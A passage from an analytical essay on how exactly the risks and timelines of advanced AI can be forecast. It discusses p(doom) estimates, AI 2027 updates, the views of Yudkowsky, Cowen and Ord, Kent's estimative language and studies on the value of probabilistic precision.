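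The headline event is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. At launch, the models' estimates of its probability were 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. A panel of human experts, answering a similar question a few months earlier, gave 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100.

Forecasts about smaller harms, such as AI-related incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, are more useful for testing the argument. Some have deadlines only months away. Harford (2026) says in *The problem with P(doom)* that these losses are observable and might reveal something about larger risks. Astronomers reason similarly from small asteroids to big ones, but they know how the frequency of impacts changes with size, while nobody knows how the frequency of AI disasters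 changes with the number of deaths. A good record on smaller incidents would therefore give some reason to trust the same forecasters on catastrophes, but much less than astronomers have when they extrapolate to large asteroids.

AIRO's figures also contain some false precision. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, a factor of five, and the human experts' estimate was a third of the models' median. With such large disagreements, the decimal in "12.3 per cent by 2100" carries no information. Harford gives AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5 per cent instead of 6, perhaps because the models had run again. "A few per cent by 2050" would fairly summarise all these answers, and it would still be inconsistent with a risk of one in a million or one in two.

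Comparisons between AIRO's forecasts may be more reliable than the forecasts themselves. Each model's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42, under the assumption that AI abilities would grow faster over the next six months than the model had forecast. The second decimal is again doubtful, but the direction of the change could be right even if every estimate is too high.

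### Exact numbers for inexact events

An exact probability is of little use if nobody knows which event it refers to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of disaster from AI at 25 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Scribner gives Amodei's estimate as a 10 to 25 per cent chance of "a catastrophic outcome" and notes that some people use "doom" to include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

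The difference affects the Institute's comparison of Amodei's 25 per cent with its experts' 2 per cent by 2050. If Amodei meant extinction, the disagreement is very large, since the experts' event requires only a tenth of the population to die. If he meant a broader class of catastrophes, some of which kill few people, both estimates could be roughly right.

A forecast, like the carpenter's right angle in Aristotle, has to be exact in the respect that its purpose requires, so defining the event more exactly does not always improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because passing exams does not even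 show that an AI can replace workers. The definition made the question easy to settle by replacing the event people cared about with a narrower one. Harford similarly describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops.

### Dates that come due

AI timelines have better grounds than estimates of extinction risk. Researchers can measure trends in what AI does, and people will be able to check most of the dates when they arrive. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over the work of programming and becoming superintelligent in 2027. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that 2027 was only the forecasters' most likely single year, and that their medians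 were later. The most likely year can have a probability well below half, so the title sounds more exact than the forecast was.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the quantities they had predicted was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. Nobody can measure the error in an estimated probability of extinction this way.

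Their dates have also moved a good deal. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The project had based such forecasts on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that this method has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

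The largest change came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. They now all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

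That forecast is less exact than it may appear. The range is thirty points wide, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. The group's methods give dates for the AI researcher's arrival from February 2027 to mid-2028. In December 2025 the group had also added a disclaimer to the *AI 2027* forecast that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement, because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Intuition does not make a forecast falsely precise if the forecasters admit to it and give a wide enough range. It will be clearer at the start of 2028 whether this range is wide enough, although people may still disagree about what counts as "virtually all tasks".

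Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

One such miss does not show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. Events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 2.3 per cent should happen about once in 43 cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who think AI is lethally dangerous, had a reason to pick this case. The miss is still evidence, because a rival who had said 23 per cent would have given the event ten times the chance and would deserve more trust on the next question about AI and mathematics. A series of misses in the same direction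 would be more serious. The page also reports that the Metaculus forecast for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033 in successive years. Good forecasters change their minds, but nobody should be able to predict in which direction. None of this bears directly on p(doom), because mastering mathematics earlier than expected does not in itself make an AI more likely to kill anyone.

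Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date. They cite the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. They are right that someone can foresee a technology without knowing when it will arrive. But they also write that "we know" smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous. Although this claim contains no number, it expresses confidence close to 100 per cent, so it needs stronger grounds than Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" does.

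## When refusing a number is an excuse for vagueness

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason for not naming a date, and a forecaster who cannot tell when something will happen should not pretend to know. But Aristotle's rule also forbids accepting too little exactness, such as merely persuasive arguments from a mathematician. A speaker who declines to give a number may be showing restraint because the subject allows none, or may be evading the question by choosing to be less exact than they could be.

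A number is useful because other people can check it against events and use it to decide what to do. Words can serve both purposes too, so a fair test of someone who declines to give a number is whether they say what would count against their claim and what the uncertainty implies for action. A doctor showing restraint might decline to put a percentage on a patient's recovery, but say that the fever should fall by Friday if the diagnosis is right and that the patient should stay in hospital until then. A doctor who says only that recovery is hard to predict gives the patient nothing to check or act on.

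### Yudkowsky, Cowen and Ord

Yudkowsky explained his own reluctance in 2021, in a dialogue where he argues with imagined opponents. One is a version of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected from the growth of computing power that AI would match human intelligence in about 2010. Yudkowsky objects that the date also depends on how fast people learn to build AI, and on how much computing power they need at each stage of that learning. Nobody could plot either on a graph, so even a perfect forecast of computing power would not give a date. He makes much the same objection to a 2020 report, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, that gave 2050 as its median date.

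He would not name a year himself. He feared that turning his intuitions into probabilities would make them worse, and he thought dates were bad for people's mental health. But he admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

Yudkowsky clearly advises planning for two years' warning at most. He is less clear about what would count against him, because his median, "well before 2050", covers many years and leaves half the probability for later ones. He was more specific about the near term, suspecting that enlarging the AI designs of the time would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-3, but developers have also changed how they train it, so people can still argue about whether he was wrong.

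The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that nobody can score an undated forecast, since "AI will arrive eventually" cannot turn out false in any particular year. His stated probabilities might be worse than his intuitions, but he could find out by writing some down and comparing them with what happens. He says that people who can use their models to date the arrival of AI should also be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. He has reasons for refusing to give numbers, but the refusal spares him a kind of correction that he thinks others should face.

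The economist Tyler Cowen objects more generally to forecasting AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as "pretty unlikely" and extinction as a "distant possibility" like any other. He also suspects that arguing about the subject makes people gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything might end than how it might hold together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

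Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty does not make a danger safe to ignore. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but few people would conclude that they need not worry. Alexander does not think history supplies a reassuring frequency either. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have not killed everyone, but on his count a more intelligent species has succeeded its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and the predecessor died out each time. Counting scenarios also does not give a probability. If someone listed a hundred things the aliens might want, and only one was fatal, the chance of death would not therefore be one in a hundred, because the list could have been any length. Alexander puts the chance of extinction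 from AI at 33 per cent, and asks which number Cowen means by "distant possibility".

Alexander leaves out part of Cowen's case. Cowen thinks the long calm most Americans have lived through is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose instead. He also supports AI safety work and has funded some of it. So he does say what his uncertainty implies for action, but he does not say what would change his mind. His agnosticism is also one-sided. In the same post he expects the good from radical technological change to "considerably outweigh the bad", which is a forecast of effects he says nobody can foresee. Someone who really had no idea could not rule out a 30 per cent chance of extinction, and going ahead with AI at that risk would need a much better defence.

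For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that Cowen also called recent AI progress unpredictable, while the people who predicted it correctly are now worried about controlling AI. This is some evidence against general agnosticism, although predicting what AI will be able to do is not the same as predicting whether it will kill anyone.

Alexander's own advice on total uncertainty is wrong too. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But only one of "AI will kill everyone", "AI will kill some people but not everyone" and "AI will kill nobody" can be true, so they cannot all have a probability of 50 per cent.

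Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, also thinks "we don't know" is the best short answer to when advanced AI will arrive. In an interview in July 2026 he listed fourteen common mistakes about AI timelines. One is to take a forecaster's central date without the error bars. Another is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. He compares a government's position to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town should prepare for both possibilities rather than pick the date it likes best. It needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start on earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

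Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has doubled the speed of scientific progress. His 80 per cent interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. The range is too wide to predict the date precisely, but he still draws practical advice from it. A five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it would still be a better choice than a quick project if it would otherwise do ten times as much good.

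People now working on AI probably won't be able to check the far end of Ord's range, but they can check the near end. If he divides the remaining 20 per cent evenly between the two ends, he gives such AI about a 10 per cent chance of arriving before the middle of 2029, so an arrival by then would count against him. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, would presumably put the chance much higher.

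### Words and numbers

Cowen's "distant possibility" resembles "serious possibility", the phrase used in a 1951 American intelligence estimate for the chance of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and found that they had meant different odds by it, ranging from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

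Kent's remedy was to tie a few expressions to numbers. "Probable" was to mean 75 per cent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" 93 per cent, give or take about 6. He and a colleague had begun with eleven levels of probability, but decided that their evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions and reduced the number to five. He also allowed analysts to refuse to give odds. If they could say only that something was neither certain nor impossible, they should call it simply "possible", which would alert the reader to the need for a contingency plan. Kent objected to "serious possibility", which hints at odds without stating any. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that showed general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about many other terms.

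In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured what is lost through vague language. Unlike most people in the AI dispute, they quote Aristotle's rule. They argue that it leaves open where the limit of justifiable precision lies in any given field, and that only evidence can settle this.

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people gave percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The researchers scored the forecasts by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 60 per cent to an event scores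 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) if it happens and 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) if it does not.

They then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a wider category, to imitate an analyst who uses words. With two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", the average error rose by 31 per cent. With three it rose by 12 per cent, and with seven equal categories by only 2 per cent. For superforecasters the rises were 562, 236 and 40 per cent. These rises are so large partly because superforecasters had little error to begin with. If a forecaster gives 98 per cent to an event that happens, rounding the forecast to 75 per cent multiplies the error by about 156, even though 75 per cent is not a bad forecast. Most people therefore lose little accuracy if they use seven well-defined terms, but a good deal if they say only "likely".

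The study probably understates how much is lost by using words instead of numbers, because it assumes that everyone reads a term the same way, and Kent's colleagues read the same term differently. It also gives Yudkowsky some reason to worry less about numbers. An hour of training in probability helped forecasters make finer distinctions that improved their accuracy. Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference once Friedman and colleagues controlled for forecasting skill.

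These results may not carry over to forecasts of AI extinction. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot show what precision is worth over several years. Judges could also record the outcomes, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, which nobody can do with forecasts of extinction. The findings are more relevant to forecasts of smaller AI harms with close deadlines, like some of those in AIRO.

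The value of precision also depends on the size of the probability. Barbara Mellers, one of the co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that using words instead of numbers still made geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This was true for superforecasters, whose error rose by 86 per cent on average when their forecasts of 14 per cent or less were rounded to seven categories. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding raised the average error by 3 per cent and slightly reduced the median error. On a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rounding these low forecasts made the whole group more accurate on average. Many estimates of extinction from AI are in this range, and the tournament results support stating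 them exactly only for very good forecasters.

### Between one number and none

People who distrust both "10 per cent" and "a serious possibility" have another option. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving an exact best guess and saying how easily it would change. For example, a forecaster might give a best guess of 0.37 but expect it to double or halve after another hour's thought. Lewis calls an estimate resilient if it resists change. A person might put the chance at 50 per cent both that a coin will land heads and that it is before noon in a town they have never heard of. More research would hardly change the coin estimate, but a few seconds online would move the town estimate almost to 0 or 100 per cent.

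A statement of resilience would make p(doom) figures much easier to interpret, because it would distinguish a researcher who has settled on 10 per cent after years of work from one who might say 3 or 30 next week. It would also partly show what would count against the claim. The main objection is that listeners will remember the number and forget the rest, as happened with Hubinger's "more than". When readers of his post raised a similar worry, Lewis answered that if people are going to fix on a number, it may as well be the most accurate one available. That is reasonable among colleagues who will hear the whole sentence, but less reasonable on television.

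An imprecise credence is a range of probabilities held instead of a single number. It differs from Lewis's proposal because the person has no best guess within the range. Suppose that one theory of AI implies extinction and another implies survival, and that both predict everything observed so far equally well. The evidence then gives no reason to move, whether someone began by giving the first theory 2 per cent or 30. If neither starting point is more reasonable than the other, "2 to 30 per cent" may be as exact an answer as the subject allows.

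Friedman and colleagues point out that if a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, the range gives the same expected value as its midpoint, which here is 16 per cent. A defender of imprecise credences can reply that there is no evidence for the further claim that the values are equally likely. But this reply leads to the main objection, that someone who cannot weigh the values in a range against one another may be unable to decide what to do.

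The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) opens *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* without a best guess or a range. He writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position, and his opening figures are hypothetical. He wonders whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years and did little about it. He also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

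Gowers does say what his uncertainty implies. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. His calculation also shows that an estimate of the total risk is sometimes unnecessary, because a fall from 30 per cent to 29.9 saves as many expected lives as a fall from 1 per cent to 0.9. But the calculation requires an estimate of how much mathematicians can help, which may be just as hard to make.

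### How much exactness a decision needs

The total risk matters when a safeguard removes a fixed share of it. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of a 1,000-unit loss by a tenth, for example from 10 per cent to 9. If the initial chance is *p*, the safeguard saves an average of 0.1 × *p* × 1,000, or 100*p*, units. This is more than its cost when *p* is above 1 per cent.

Someone whose credence is 2 to 30 per cent should buy the safeguard, because it saves 2 units on average at the bottom of the range and 30 at the top. Narrowing this very wide range would not change the choice. The buyer already knows enough, like the carpenter, who needs the right angle only as exact as the work requires. A range of 0.1 to 30 per cent does not settle the choice, because at the bottom the safeguard saves only a tenth of what it costs. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent is only one percentage point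 wide, but it does not settle the choice either, because it includes the break-even point of 1 per cent. The medians from the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for AI experts, also fall on opposite sides of that point.

Turning the range into a single number does not always help. A person who considers every value between 0.1 and 30 per cent equally likely has an average of about 15 per cent. Another person might spread belief evenly by ratio, so that the chance is as likely to be between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 1 and 10 per cent. That person's average is about 5 per cent. Both would buy the safeguard at a cost of 1 unit. At a cost of 10, it would be worth buying only if the chance were above 10 per cent, so the first person would buy it and the second would not, even though they have the same evidence about the danger.

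A decision may need a more exact estimate than the evidence allows. More research would help if it could show whether the chance is above or below 1 per cent, but not if it could only distinguish 12 per cent from 20. Meanwhile, a choice is unavoidable, because going without the safeguard is one of the options. Someone with a range of 0.1 to 30 per cent might say, "I don't know whether the chance is above 1 per cent. I will buy the safeguard, because I lose at most 0.9 units if the chance is low and gain as many as 29 if it is high. I will stop paying if research shows that the chance is below 1 per cent." This person has said what they will do and what would change their decision, without giving a best guess.
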